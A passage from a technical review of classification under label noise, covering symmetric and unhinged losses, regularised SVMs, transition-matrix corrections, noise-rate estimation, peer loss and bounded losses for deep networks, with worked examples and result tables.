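The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^(βz)) with steepness β > 0, is a smooth version of the 0-1 loss and meets the condition with K = 1. Some of the bounded losses from 2006 and 2008 do not meet it. The table shows the sum of each loss's values at margins z and −z, with β = 1 for the sigmoid.

| Loss | Sum at z = 0 | z = 0.5 | z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1 | 1 | 1 |
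| Hinge clipped at 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hinge clipped at 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Savage | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Hinge | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Logistic | 1.39 | 1.45 | 2.25 |

The hinge clipped at 2 is Collobert and colleagues' ramp loss with s = −1, and Xu and colleagues used the hinge clipped at 1. A small example shows how clipping at 1 can go wrong. Suppose a learner must choose between classifiers A and B. A gives every example a margin of 0.5 and so makes no errors. B gives 45% of the examples a margin of 2 and 55% a margin of −2.

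| Average loss | A (no errors) | B (55% errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped at 1, clean labels | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Clipped at 1, 10% flipped | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Clipped at 2, clean labels | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Clipped at 2, 10% flipped | 0.60 | 1.08 |

With the hinge clipped at 1, flipping a tenth of the labels gives the worse classifier the lower loss. The noise adds ρ times the sum in the earlier table, which is smaller for scores far from zero, so it favours extreme scores. The problem disappears if the learner can scale up a linear score without limit, because the clipped hinge then approaches the 0-1 loss. That is why (20, 0) had the lowest clipped loss on Long and Servedio's four points. The SVM's penalty on the weights prevents this unlimited scaling.

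Van Rooyen and colleagues tested two other nonconvex losses, TangentBoost and t-logistic with t = 2, on the four points, with γ = 1/60 and 30% of the labels flipped. The t-logistic loss is a relative of the logistic loss that grows only logarithmically for negative margins. To guard against local minima, they evaluated the risk on a fine grid of weights and also ran an optimiser from 100 random starting points. Both methods found the minimum near (0.2, 1.3) for TangentBoost and (1.03, 5.1) for t-logistic. Both classifiers misclassify the two penalizers because the second weight exceeds the first.

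The t-logistic result is better evidence than the TangentBoost result that noise can make a nonconvex loss fail, because with clean labels the t-logistic loss produces a classifier that gets all four points right. TangentBoost penalises large positive margins and misclassifies the penalizers even without noise, at weights of roughly (0.6, 3.2), so its failure here is a problem of accuracy rather than noise tolerance.

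### How the symmetric losses performed

Ghosh and colleagues compared the sigmoid loss and the ramp loss (the hinge loss clipped at 2) with ordinary SVMs on five synthetic and five public data sets, measuring accuracy on clean test labels. In one synthetic problem, two rectangular classes of different sizes lay on either side of a vertical line, and one class had three times as many examples as the other. The linear SVM's accuracy was 92.3% with 10% of the labels flipped and 75.8% with 40% flipped, while accuracy with both symmetric losses stayed above 99%.

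The differences were smaller on real data. The table gives accuracies for linear classifiers on two of the public sets.

| Data set | Flipped | SVM | Squared loss | Ramp | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0% | 96.8% | 97.4% | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| Breast cancer | 40% | 88.8% | 88.1% | 93.2% | 92.6% |
| Ionosphere | 0% | 85.2% | 85.6% | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Ionosphere | 40% | 70.3% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 74.2% |

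With 40% of the labels flipped, the standard deviations over ten random splits were between 4 and 7 points, about as large as the gaps. The symmetric losses also lost accuracy on both sets, although in theory noise does not move their minimisers. The proof covers the exact minimiser of the expected risk, but Ghosh and colleagues had a few hundred examples and minimised a nonconvex loss by gradient descent from three starting points.

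They chose the SVM's constant C from 10, 100, 500 and 1,000. All of these values penalise large weights only lightly, which matters a good deal for noise tolerance.

### Why squared loss is tolerant too

The squared loss (f(x) − y)² is not symmetric, because its two values sum to 2t² + 2 at a score of t. Manwani and Sastry nevertheless proved that it tolerates uniform noise when the score is linear. Expanding the square gives f² − 2yf + 1, in which the label affects only the middle term. Uniform noise multiplies the average of that term by 1 − 2ρ. Writing f as (1 − 2ρ)·g then gives

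noisy risk of f = (1 − 2ρ)²·(clean risk of g) + a constant.

The best g is therefore the best classifier for clean labels. The best f is the same function multiplied by 1 − 2ρ, which makes its scores smaller but does not change their signs. The argument works for any family that contains every positive multiple of its members. Manwani and Sastry show that it also covers Fisher's linear discriminant, an older statistical method equivalent to minimising a squared loss.

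This kind of tolerance preserves errors as well as correct answers. On the four points with γ = 0.05 and clean labels, squared loss gives weights of about (1.13, 2.10) and misclassifies both penalizers. Squared loss is smallest when a positive example scores 1, and weights large enough to bring the penalizers near 1 would push the score of (1, 0) far above it. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that squared loss misclassifies the penalizers for every γ below 1/12. With 10% of the labels flipped, the weights shrink to (0.90, 1.68) and the same two points are still misclassified.

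### The unhinged loss

A convex loss can be symmetric only if it is a straight line. If ℓ(t, +1) is convex and the two losses sum to K, then ℓ(t, −1) = K − ℓ(t, +1). For this to be convex as well, ℓ(t, +1) must also be concave, and only straight lines are both. Van Rooyen and colleagues therefore proposed the loss

1 − z,

which is the hinge loss without its flat section, and called it the "unhinged" loss. Apart from scaling and added constants, it is the only useful convex loss that meets the condition. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, prove a similar uniqueness result for many classes.

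Long and Servedio's theorem does not apply to the unhinged loss because, like the corrected logistic loss, it keeps falling as the margin grows and so is not a convex potential. With ρ = 0.1, raising the score of (1, 0) by one unit lowers the loss by 1 for 90% of its copies and raises it by 1 for the other 10%, so the average loss falls by 0.8 whatever the starting score. Lemire Paquin and colleagues contrast this with the sigmoid and ramp losses, which are robust because they reduce the influence of misclassified examples. The unhinged loss instead keeps the full influence of correctly classified examples.

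A loss with no lower limit needs a limit on the weights. With a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² added to the average loss, setting the derivative to zero gives

w = (1/λ)·(average of y·x over the training examples).

With a kernel, the score of a new input x becomes

f(x) = (1/λ)·[π·(average similarity to the positives) − (1 − π)·(average similarity to the negatives)],

where π is the share of positives. These averages are called kernel means. For balanced classes, this is the classifier that Biggio and colleagues' kernel correction approaches as μ nears 0.5, and uniform noise again shortens the expected weight vector without changing its direction. The user needs no optimiser, and doesn't need to tune λ, which changes only the scale of the scores. With most kernels, however, an exact prediction requires comparing the new input with every training example.

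Van Rooyen and colleagues point out that Servedio had already proved in 1999 that this classifier tolerates a general class of label noise when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. Their own result needs no assumption about the inputs.

For the four points with γ = 0.05, the inputs sum to the direction (1.15, 0.15). The scores are 1.15 for (1, 0), 0.05 for each penalizer and 0.095 for the puller. These are all positive, so all four points are classified correctly. The expected direction is the same at every noise rate below 1/2.

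It is just as easy to make the method fail, even when every label is correct. For the two positive points (1, 10) and (1, −1), the weights (1, 0) classify both correctly. But the method uses the sum of the inputs, (2, 9), which gives the second point a score of 2 − 9 = −7 because the distant first point dominates the sum. Squared loss avoids this failure because (1, 0) gives both points a score of exactly 1.

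| Points classified correctly, at any uniform noise rate below 1/2 | Squared loss | Unhinged loss |
|---|---|---|
| Long and Servedio's four points, γ = 0.05 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| (1, 10) and (1, −1) | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Both losses tolerate uniform noise in both problems. The positions of the inputs determine which loss gives a good classifier, and van Rooyen and colleagues say that neither is better in general.

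### Strong regularisation as a defence

An ordinary SVM becomes the unhinged classifier if the penalty on its weights is large enough. Write the SVM's objective as the average hinge loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖², and let R be the length of the longest input in feature space. The solution's weight vector is never longer than 1/√λ, so no score can exceed R/√λ in absolute value. If λ is at least R², every score lies between −1 and 1, so no margin z is above 1 and the hinge loss equals the unhinged loss, 1 − z, on every example.

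Van Rooyen and colleagues conclude that a strongly regularised SVM tolerates uniform noise. The result holds when the score has no constant term or when that term is also penalised. Other smooth convex potentials approach the same classifier as the regularisation strength λ grows, because all the scores then stay near zero, where any smooth loss is nearly linear.

The farthest of the four points is at distance 1 from the origin, so λ = 1 is enough for the SVM to classify all four correctly at any noise rate below 1/2. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes no penalty on the weights.

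In the usual form of the SVM, C equals 1/(nλ) for n training examples. With an RBF kernel, R is 1, so the guarantee applies when C is at most 1/n, or 0.001 for 1,000 examples. The smallest C that Ghosh and colleagues tried was 10, so their experiments show that weakly regularised SVMs perform worse with label noise, but not how SVMs with a small C would perform.

An SVM regularised this strongly also has the weakness of the unhinged loss. It misclassifies (1, −1) in the two-point problem with clean labels, whereas a lightly regularised SVM classifies both points correctly.

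### Experiments with the unhinged loss

Van Rooyen and colleagues first drew training sets of 800 examples from Long and Servedio's points. The average error of the hinge loss over 125 trials was 15% with a tenth of the labels flipped and 42% with 40% flipped. The unhinged loss made no errors at either rate. (They introduce the example with γ = 1/2, but at that value the exact minimiser of the hinge risk gets every point right at both noise rates, so they probably used a smaller γ.)

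They then used public data sets. The table gives average errors for telling handwritten zeros from sevens (USPS) and for classifying DNA sequences (splice).

| Flipped labels | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS, hinge | 0% | 10% | 19% | 31% | 39% |
| USPS, squared | 0% | 1% | 5% | 14% | 30% |
| USPS, unhinged | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Splice, hinge | 5% | 15% | 21% | 25% | 31% |
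| Splice, squared | 2% | 4% | 7% | 14% | 28% |
| Splice, unhinged | 19% | 19% | 19% | 19% | 22% |

On USPS, the unhinged classifier is still 98% accurate when 40% of its training labels are wrong. Noise hardly affects it on splice either, but its error there is 19% even with clean labels, and squared loss is better until somewhere between 30% and 40% noise. Using the unhinged loss as a precaution when the splice labels are clean would produce more than nine times as many errors as using squared loss.

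Squared loss is noise-tolerant in theory, but its error rises steeply on both data sets, probably because the samples are finite. The squared-loss solution multiplies the average of y·x by the inverse of a matrix describing how the features vary together, which magnifies random errors in directions where the inputs vary little. The unhinged solution uses the average directly, so it doesn't magnify these errors.

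Low error can also be misleading on unbalanced data. On the housing data, where about 7% of the examples are positive, the unhinged loss kept its error at 5% with up to 30% of the labels flipped, mostly by classifying nearly everything as negative. Its scores ranked a random positive above a random negative only about 31% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

For the four-point test, van Rooyen and colleagues set λ to 10⁻¹⁶, which is practically no regularisation, and they report no other value for the public data. They therefore tested the hinge loss without the regularisation that, by their own theorem, could have protected it. They say they meant to show only that the unhinged loss's robustness is more than theoretical, not that the loss is better than the others.

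### Using a richer family of functions

Van Rooyen and colleagues describe another way to tolerate uniform noise, which is to keep the ordinary loss and enlarge the family of functions from which the classifier is chosen. The loss must be "classification-calibrated", meaning that the score that minimizes expected loss at each input has the sign of the more likely class. All convex potentials and the hinge loss meet this condition.

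If f can be any function, the learner can choose the best score at each input separately. For the logistic loss, the best score is log(η/(1 − η)), which is 2.20 at an input with clean η = 0.9. Uniform noise with ρ = 0.3 lowers η to 0.66 and the best score to 0.66. The score stays positive because uniform noise never moves η across 1/2.

This guarantee assumes unlimited data. Van Rooyen and colleagues describe a trade-off between using a richer family of functions, which needs a larger sample to estimate f well, and using a nonconvex loss with a linear score, which needs more computation. In practice, people usually replace "any function" with a kernel such as the RBF kernel, which can approximate any reasonable function.

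Ghosh and colleagues' results on a two-by-two checkerboard fit this explanation. A quadratic kernel can represent the true boundary exactly but few other boundaries, whereas a Gaussian (RBF) kernel is far more flexible.

| Flipped labels | SVM, quadratic | Ramp, quadratic | SVM, Gaussian | Ramp, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 15% | 90.3% | 99.3% | 96.3% | 99.1% |
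| 30% | 81.0% | 98.5% | 93.6% | 96.3% |

At 30% noise, changing the kernel recovers most of the accuracy the SVM had lost, without changing the loss function. With the ramp loss, the more flexible kernel does slightly worse, probably because it fits some of the wrong labels.

### When the flip rate is not uniform

If the flip rate depends on the input, an error that raises a symmetric loss at x from 0 to K adds (1 − 2ρ(x))·K to the noisy risk, so errors on very noisy inputs add little. Manwani and Sastry give an example with 16 points and the 0-1 loss, where the best straight line misclassifies two points. They set the flip rate to 12.5% at one of those two and to 40% at three points that line classifies correctly. A line that fixes the first error but misclassifies those three lowers the noisy risk by 0.75 and raises it by only 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so it has the lower noisy risk despite making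 four errors instead of two.

Ghosh and colleagues show that this can't happen if some function in the family has zero clean risk under a nonnegative symmetric loss. If the lowest clean risk is ε, the function that minimises the noisy risk has a clean risk of at most ε/(1 − 2ρ_max), where ρ_max is the highest flip rate at any input. With ε = 0.02 and ρ_max = 40%, this bound is 0.10.

Class-conditional noise is easier to repair because, under a symmetric loss, it changes only the relative weight of the two classes. Apart from added constants, it multiplies the loss on truly positive examples by 1 − 2ρ+ and the loss on truly negative examples by 1 − 2ρ−. With flip rates of ρ+ = 0.3 and ρ− = 0.1, the factors are 0.4 and 0.8, so a missed positive counts half as much as a false alarm during training.

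Ghosh and colleagues restore the balance by multiplying the loss on every example recorded as negative by

k = (1 − ρ+ + ρ−)/(1 − ρ− + ρ+).

In the example k = 0.8/1.2 = 2/3. The factor for true positives becomes 0.7 − 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.5, and the factor for true negatives becomes 0.9 × 2/3 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the noisy risk is again a multiple of the clean risk plus a constant. The class weights 1 and 2/3 are in the same ratio, 0.6 to 0.4, that Natarajan and colleagues derived for the 0-1 loss, so the learner again needs the difference between the two noise rates. With a symmetric loss, the linear relation holds for the loss that the learner minimises, which is not true of a weighted hinge or logistic loss.

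## Many classes and unknown noise rates: transition matrices, 2013 to 2026

With two classes, the rates ρ+ and ρ− describe class-conditional noise completely. With K classes, a mislabelled example can take any of K − 1 wrong labels, so the description needs a table. The transition matrix T holds, in row i and column j, the probability that an example of true class i gets the label j. Each row sums to 1. If η is now the list of true class probabilities at an input, the probabilities of the recorded labels are

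noisy η = Tᵀη, or for each label j: noisy ηⱼ = Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ·ηᵢ.

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, gave two ways to train a neural network with T. An invented example shows how they work. Doctors grade scans for a disease and tend to understate its severity:

| True grade | Recorded "none" | Recorded "mild" | Recorded "severe" |
|---|---|---|---|
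| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Severe | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### Backward correction

Backward correction extends Natarajan and colleagues' corrected loss to many classes. Let ℓ be the list of ordinary losses for one prediction, with an entry for each possible label, and let c be the list of corrected losses. For every true class, the corrected loss should average to the ordinary one. That requirement is Tc = ℓ, so c = T⁻¹ℓ. In the example,

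c(none) = ℓ(none)

c(mild) = −0.25·ℓ(none) + 1.25·ℓ(mild)

c(severe) = 0.25·ℓ(none) − 1.25·ℓ(mild) + 2·ℓ(severe).

Suppose a scan is truly severe and the network gives the three grades probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for many classes, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the label, so its values for the three grades are 2.30, 1.61 and 0.36. The corrected loss is 1.44 if the doctor wrote "mild" and −0.72 if the doctor wrote "severe". Each label occurs half the time, so the corrected loss averages 0.36, the same as the cross-entropy loss on the true label.

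The negative value is a warning. If doctors recognise severe cases less often, the average stays right but the two values move apart:

| Severe cases recorded as severe | 50% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected loss, recorded "mild" | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Corrected loss, recorded "severe" | −0.72 | −9.36 | −106.51 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Standard deviation | 1.08 | 3.24 | 10.74 |

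At 0% the matrix is singular, meaning it has no inverse. A group of mild cases then gets the same labels as a group that is 20% healthy and 80% severe, and no method can tell the groups apart by their labels. When T is close to singular, Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing it with the identity matrix before inverting it, which amounts to assuming less noise.

### Forward correction

Forward correction leaves the loss alone and changes the prediction. The network's output p is meant to be a prediction of the true grade. Multiplying it by Tᵀ turns it into a prediction of the recorded grade, and the learner compares that with the recorded label:

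forward loss for label j = −log(Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ·pᵢ).

For p = (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the predicted probabilities of the recorded grades are 0.14, 0.51 and 0.35, and the losses are 1.97, 0.67 and 1.05. The losses can't be negative, and the calculation needs no inverse.

The average for a severe case is now 0.86 instead of 0.36, so the forward loss is a biased estimate of the clean loss, though the two have the same minimizer. Cross-entropy is a proper loss, so its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities of the recorded labels equal the true ones, Tᵀp = Tᵀη. If T has an inverse, that happens only at p = η. This argument assumes that the network can output η at every input. Backward correction doesn't need that assumption, because it recovers the clean risk of every function in the family.

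A nearly singular matrix still makes learning require much more data. If doctors recognise only 1% of severe cases and record the rest as mild, a network that assigns a scan a 100% probability of being mild predicts probabilities of 0.2, 0.8 and 0 for the recorded grades "none", "mild" and "severe". A network that assigns 20% to "none" and 80% to "severe" predicts 0.2, 0.792 and 0.008. These predictions are so close that the learner needs a great many scans to tell them apart.

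With two classes, forward correction also limits the influence of outliers. Under uniform noise with ρ = 0.1, the corrected model never gives a recorded label a probability below 0.1, so an example with a margin of −10 has a logistic loss of 2.30 instead of 10.00. The loss is therefore bounded and nonconvex, like the clipped hinge. It also solves Long and Servedio's four-point problem. Large multiples of the weights (1, 0) push the predicted probability of a positive label toward 0.9 at all four points, the correct value for the noisy data.

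### How the corrections performed

Patrini and colleagues flipped training labels artificially and tested on clean ones. In the results below, they changed labels in some classes to a similar class, such as truck to car or the digit 7 to 1, with the stated probability. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. IMDB is a set of film reviews in two classes, and there they also flipped 5% of the labels in the other direction.

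| Accuracy | No noise | No correction | Backward, true T | Forward, true T | Forward, estimated T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60% | 97.9% | 53.0% | 93.0% | 97.3% | 64.9% |
| IMDB, 40% | 86.7% | 58.1% | 82.1% | 80.9% | 73.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 90.1% | 89.0% | 84.4% | 89.9% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 90.1% | 53.6% | 74.3% | 87.6% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 68.5% | 63.5% | 53.8% | 68.1% | 64.2% |
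| CIFAR-100, 60% | 68.5% | 17.1% | 36.8% | 68.4% | 15.9% |

Forward correction with the true matrix comes close to the noise-free result in every row except IMDB. Backward correction is worse than doing nothing on both CIFAR sets at 20% noise. Patrini and colleagues blame either the matrix inversion or the drastic change in the loss, since both methods are optimal with infinite data. (They ran each CIFAR experiment only once.)

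The 60% rows are unusually favourable to a method that knows T. At this noise rate, most examples of an affected class carry the same wrong label, so a learner that fits the noisy labels perfectly gets those classes wrong. The noise affects five of the ten classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10, which is why the uncorrected networks score just over 50%. In CIFAR-100 it affects every class.

### Why noisy labels alone do not determine T

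Users rarely know T, and the noisy data can't reveal it without a further assumption. Suppose annotators label one kind of input positive 70% of the time and another kind 10% of the time. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | ρ+ | ρ− | Clean η of the two kinds | Correct threshold for noisy η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise only | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 and 0 | 0.40 |
| Some of each | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.87 and 0.07 | 0.425 |
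| Ambiguous inputs only | 0 | 0 | 0.7 and 0.1 | 0.50 |

All three explanations have noise rates that sum to less than 1, and they predict the same distribution of recorded labels, so the learner cannot distinguish them by collecting more data. But an input that annotators label positive 46% of the time should be classified as positive under the two explanations with label noise and as negative under the last one.

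Blanchard and colleagues resolve this with a condition they call mutual irreducibility: neither class's inputs can be described as a mixture of the other class's inputs and something else. In terms of η, some inputs must be arbitrarily close to certainly positive, and others arbitrarily close to certainly negative. Exactly one explanation of any noisy data set satisfies both this condition and the one on the sum of the rates. It is the explanation with the most label noise, shown in the top row of the table.

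Blanchard and colleagues' motivating example is a detector that has to distinguish neutrons from gamma rays. Nuclear fission emits both, and background radiation adds more, so even a laboratory can't collect a pure sample of neutrons to train on. The researchers estimate how much of the sample recorded as one class could consist of the other.

### Estimating the noise rates and T

Under mutual irreducibility, the lowest value of noisy η is ρ− and the highest is 1 − ρ+. Liu and Tao used this idea in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2016). Their correction weights each example by the clean probability of its recorded label divided by the noisy probability. For an example recorded as positive, the weight is

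η / noisy η = (noisy η − ρ−) / ((1 − ρ+ − ρ−)·noisy η).

With rates of 0.3 and 0.1, an input with noisy η = 0.46 gets a weight of 1.30 if its recorded label is positive and 0.74 if it is negative. At noisy η = 0.7 the input is certainly positive, so a negative label gets a weight of zero. Like the backward-corrected loss, the weighted loss has the right average, but its weights are never negative, so a convex loss stays convex. However, the learner has to estimate noisy η at every training input.

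The estimated rates are wrong if no input has a certain clean label. Suppose ρ+ is 0.3 and ρ- is 0.1, but clean η never exceeds 0.8. Noisy η then peaks at 0.58, so the estimate of ρ+ is 0.42 instead of 0.3. A learner using that estimate would put the threshold at a clean probability of 0.4 instead of 0.5.

Patrini and colleagues extended the idea to many classes. An anchor point is an input that certainly belongs to one class, and the probabilities of its recorded labels are that class's row of T. Their procedure is:

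1. Train a network on the noisy labels without correction.
2. For each class, find the input to which the network gives the highest probability of that recorded label, and treat it as the anchor point. (They usually took the 97th percentile instead of the maximum, to avoid relying on an outlier.)
3. Copy the network's output at that input into the class's row of T.
4. Train again with the backward or forward correction.

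This probably explains the worst result in their experiments. In the CIFAR-100 test, the noise relabeled 60% of each class as the next class in its group of five. The label "beaver", for example, appears on 40% of the beavers but on 60% of the class before it. The procedure therefore picks its beaver anchor from the wrong class. The same happens in every class, so the whole matrix shifts by one place. A network corrected with the shifted matrix learns to predict the next class, just as an uncorrected network does. The corrected network's accuracy was 15.9%, and the uncorrected network's was 17.1%.

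Lemire Paquin and colleagues mention two later methods that try to avoid depending on a few anchor points. Yao and colleagues (2020) split T into two factors that are easier to estimate. The first relates the true classes to the network's predictions. The second relates those predictions to the recorded labels and can be estimated by counting. Li and colleagues (2021) learn T and the classifier together, and prefer the matrix with the smallest determinant among those that fit the data. For two classes the determinant is 1 − ρ+ − ρ−, so making it small means assuming as much label noise as the data allow. Blanchard and colleagues' conditions also lead to this maximum-noise explanation.

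### Averaging over a group of likely examples

de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, explain why anchor points are fragile. The estimate depends on a predicted probability at a single input, and such predictions improve very slowly when inputs have many features. With ten features and a moderately smooth η, the error can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/12), so halving it takes 4,096 times as many examples. Averages over a group have an error that shrinks as 1/√n, and halving that takes four times as many.

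They therefore look for a group of examples instead of a single point. For each class, they train a binary classifier on half of the data to separate that label from the rest. They rank the other half by score and choose the cut-off that gives the group above it the largest share of that label, subject to a minimum group size. The recorded labels in this group give the class's flip probabilities. A second version replaces the ranking with a series of classifiers, trained with different penalties for leaving an example out.

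A larger group has less random error but includes more examples from other classes. The bound on the resulting error contains the factor 2/g, where g is the chance that a true member of the class gets its label minus the highest chance that a member of another class gets that label. For ten classes with 20% uniform noise, the factor is about 2.6. If 45% of each class is mislabelled as a single neighbouring class, it is 20.

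| Average error per entry of T | Anchor points | Ranking | Varying costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% uniform | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| Letter, 20% uniform | 0.044 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| CIFAR-10, 45% to one class | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.015 |
| MNIST, 45% to one class | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| Satellite, 45% to one class | 0.039 | 0.044 | 0.045 |

On the Letter data set, which has 26 classes, the anchor-point estimate's average error of 0.044 adds up to more than 1.1 per class, out of a possible 2. That makes it nearly useless there, while the new estimates are good. Their advantage is less consistent in the harder setting, where the ranking version is less accurate than the anchor-point estimate in four of the seven reported comparisons. De Juan and colleagues used only artificial noise, and they measured errors in T rather than the accuracy of classifiers trained with it.

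### Peer loss

*Peer Loss Functions* (Liu and Guo, 2019) presents a way to train classifiers without estimating the noise rates. The method borrows from peer prediction, which studies how to reward people for honest reports that nobody can check. One peer prediction scheme rewards a person for agreeing with someone else's report on the same task. It also subtracts a score for agreement between reports on unrelated tasks, so someone who always gives the same answer earns nothing on average.

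In training, the classifier's predictions are the reports and the noisy labels are the reference. For each example n, the learner draws two other examples, n₁ and n₂, at random and computes

peer loss = ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) − ℓ(f(xₙ₁), yₙ₂).

The subtracted term pairs the input of one example with the label of another, so it measures agreement by chance.

For the 0-1 loss, the average peer loss equals minus twice the covariance between the indicators of a positive prediction and a positive recorded label. Class-conditional noise replaces η with (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)·η + ρ−. The added constant ρ− doesn't affect the covariance, so the noise only multiplies the covariance by 1 − ρ+ − ρ−. If the rates sum to less than 1, this factor is positive, so in any family of classifiers, the one with the lowest peer risk on noisy labels also has the lowest peer risk on clean labels.

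If the classes are equally common, the clean peer risk is the error rate minus 1/2, so minimising one minimises the other. Otherwise, the classifier with the lowest clean peer risk may not have the lowest error rate. The covariance is π(1 − π) times the difference between the true positive rate and the false positive rate, where π is the share of positives, so minimising the peer risk maximises balanced accuracy. A learner can also maximise balanced accuracy by setting class weights from the recorded labels alone.

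Suppose 10% of examples are positive. A classifier that always predicts "negative" has an error rate of 10% and a peer risk of 0. One that finds 90% of the positives but mislabels 20% of the negatives has an error rate of 19% and a peer risk of −0.126, so minimizing peer loss selects the second classifier. Multiplying the subtracted term by a suitable constant makes peer risk rank classifiers by error rate again, but the constant depends on the noise rates.

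With the logistic loss, the curved parts of the two terms cancel on average, leaving minus the covariance between the score and an indicator that the recorded label is positive. This equals van Rooyen and colleagues' unhinged loss on centred scores, up to a factor and a constant. It has no lower bound either, so a flexible network needs some limit on its scores.

### When the true matrix is not enough

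Many researchers blamed the weak practical results of loss correction on poor estimates of T. Feng and colleagues tested this by using the true matrix in forward correction. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy with the correction rose above that of uncorrected training, peaked early, and then fell to the same level.

In the disease example, the model's predictions for the severe scan are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and the doctor has wrongly labeled it "mild". Ordinary cross-entropy pushes the score for "mild" up with a slope of 0.8 and the score for "severe" down with a slope of 0.7. Forward correction accounts for the fact that half of all severe cases are labeled "mild". This shrinks the slopes to 0.11 and 0.01, so the wrong label has little effect at first.

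But the small push is still in the wrong direction. The forward loss for this scan is −log(0.8·p(mild) + 0.5·p(severe)), which is lowest when p(mild) = 1. A network that can treat each scan separately will eventually put all its probability on the class most likely to produce the recorded label, which here is mild. Under uniform noise, that class is always the recorded label itself, so the network memorises the same labels as one trained without correction.

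*Label Noise* (2023) proposes a lower limit on the training loss, because noisy labels imply a minimum average loss that a network can't beat without memorising them. If a network correctly predicts with certainty that a group of scans is severe, but half are labelled "mild", its average forward loss is log 2, or 0.69. Memorising each label would reduce it to 0.46, so a training loss below 0.69 on these scans is a sign that the network is fitting individual errors.

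Feng and colleagues also try other remedies, starting from an encoder (the part of a network that turns an image into features) pretrained on unlabelled images, and training on blends of pairs of images, a technique called mixup. With 90% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, a linear classifier on the frozen encoder reached 82.5% accuracy, compared with 42.9% for plain forward correction and 76.0% for DivideMix, which separates suspect labels from trusted ones and treats the suspect examples as unlabelled. At 20% noise, however, DivideMix scored 96.1% and the frozen-encoder version 88.1%. A version that also trains the encoder scored 95.6% at 20% noise but only 68.5% at 90%. The conclusion that corrected losses are fully competitive is therefore too strong.

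### Noise that people produced

Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs in 14 classes with naturally noisy labels, is a harder test, because nobody designed its errors to fit a transition matrix. These are accuracies that Feng and colleagues list:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 69.03% |
| Forward correction | 69.84% |
| T revised during training (T-Rev) | 71.01% |
| Mixup, without T | 71.29% |
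| Two-factor estimate of T (DualT) | 71.49% |
| Forward correction, pretrained encoder and mixup | 72.24% |
| DivideMix | 74.76% |

The forward figure comes from Patrini and colleagues, who had the advantage of computing T from images with both a noisy and a checked label. The gain was less than a point, compared with gains of 30 points and more with artificial noise. Patrini's group also trained the same network on the 50,000 checked images alone and got 75.19%, better than any method in the table. Fine-tuning the forward-corrected network on those images raised it to 80.38%, but they didn't fine-tune an uncorrected network for comparison, so it is unknown how much the correction contributed.

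The gains are probably small partly because real errors depend on the image as well as its class. A separate matrix T(x) for every input could describe this, but data with one label per input can't determine it. If annotators would label an input positive 60% of the time, it may be a clear positive with a flip rate of 40%, or an ambiguous input with no noise. Labels on neighbouring inputs can't distinguish the two cases unless the flip rates vary smoothly or follow some other rule.

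*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) found that methods based on a single estimated matrix do much worse under instance-dependent noise than under uniform noise. Even under uniform noise, the estimates from Li and colleagues' joint method became much worse once more than half of the labels were wrong. Researchers still use such matrices with other components. *Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Imprecise Class Labels* (2025), for example, combines a forward-corrected loss with a method for learning image features, and tests the combination on human-annotated labels with error rates of 9% to 40%.

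Collecting more labels per example addresses the problem more directly. When Feng and colleagues raised the number of noisy labels per CIFAR-10 image from one to ten, forward correction with the true matrix became nearly as accurate as a hypothetical method that discards every wrong label. The probabilities predicted with forward correction also became much more reliable.

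## Bounded losses for deep networks, 2017 to 2026

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) trained several kinds of deep network on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with random labels. According to Lemire Paquin and colleagues, the networks fitted these labels easily, and Zhang's group concluded that they had enough capacity to memorise the entire training set. When only some of the labels are wrong, such a network can still learn to reproduce the errors.

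Many researchers have tried to prevent this by replacing cross-entropy with a loss that limits the influence of unlikely labels. These losses need no transition matrix and require no other changes to the training program.

### The symmetry condition with many classes

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the theory of symmetric losses from two classes to K. A loss is symmetric if its values for the K possible labels add up to the same constant C for every prediction. Under uniform noise, the recorded label is right with probability 1 − ρ, and each of the K − 1 wrong labels has probability ρ/(K − 1). The losses on the wrong labels add up to C minus the loss on the right one. If R is the clean risk, then

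noisy risk = (1 − ρ)·R + (ρ/(K − 1))·(C − R) = (1 − ρK/(K − 1))·R + ρC/(K − 1).

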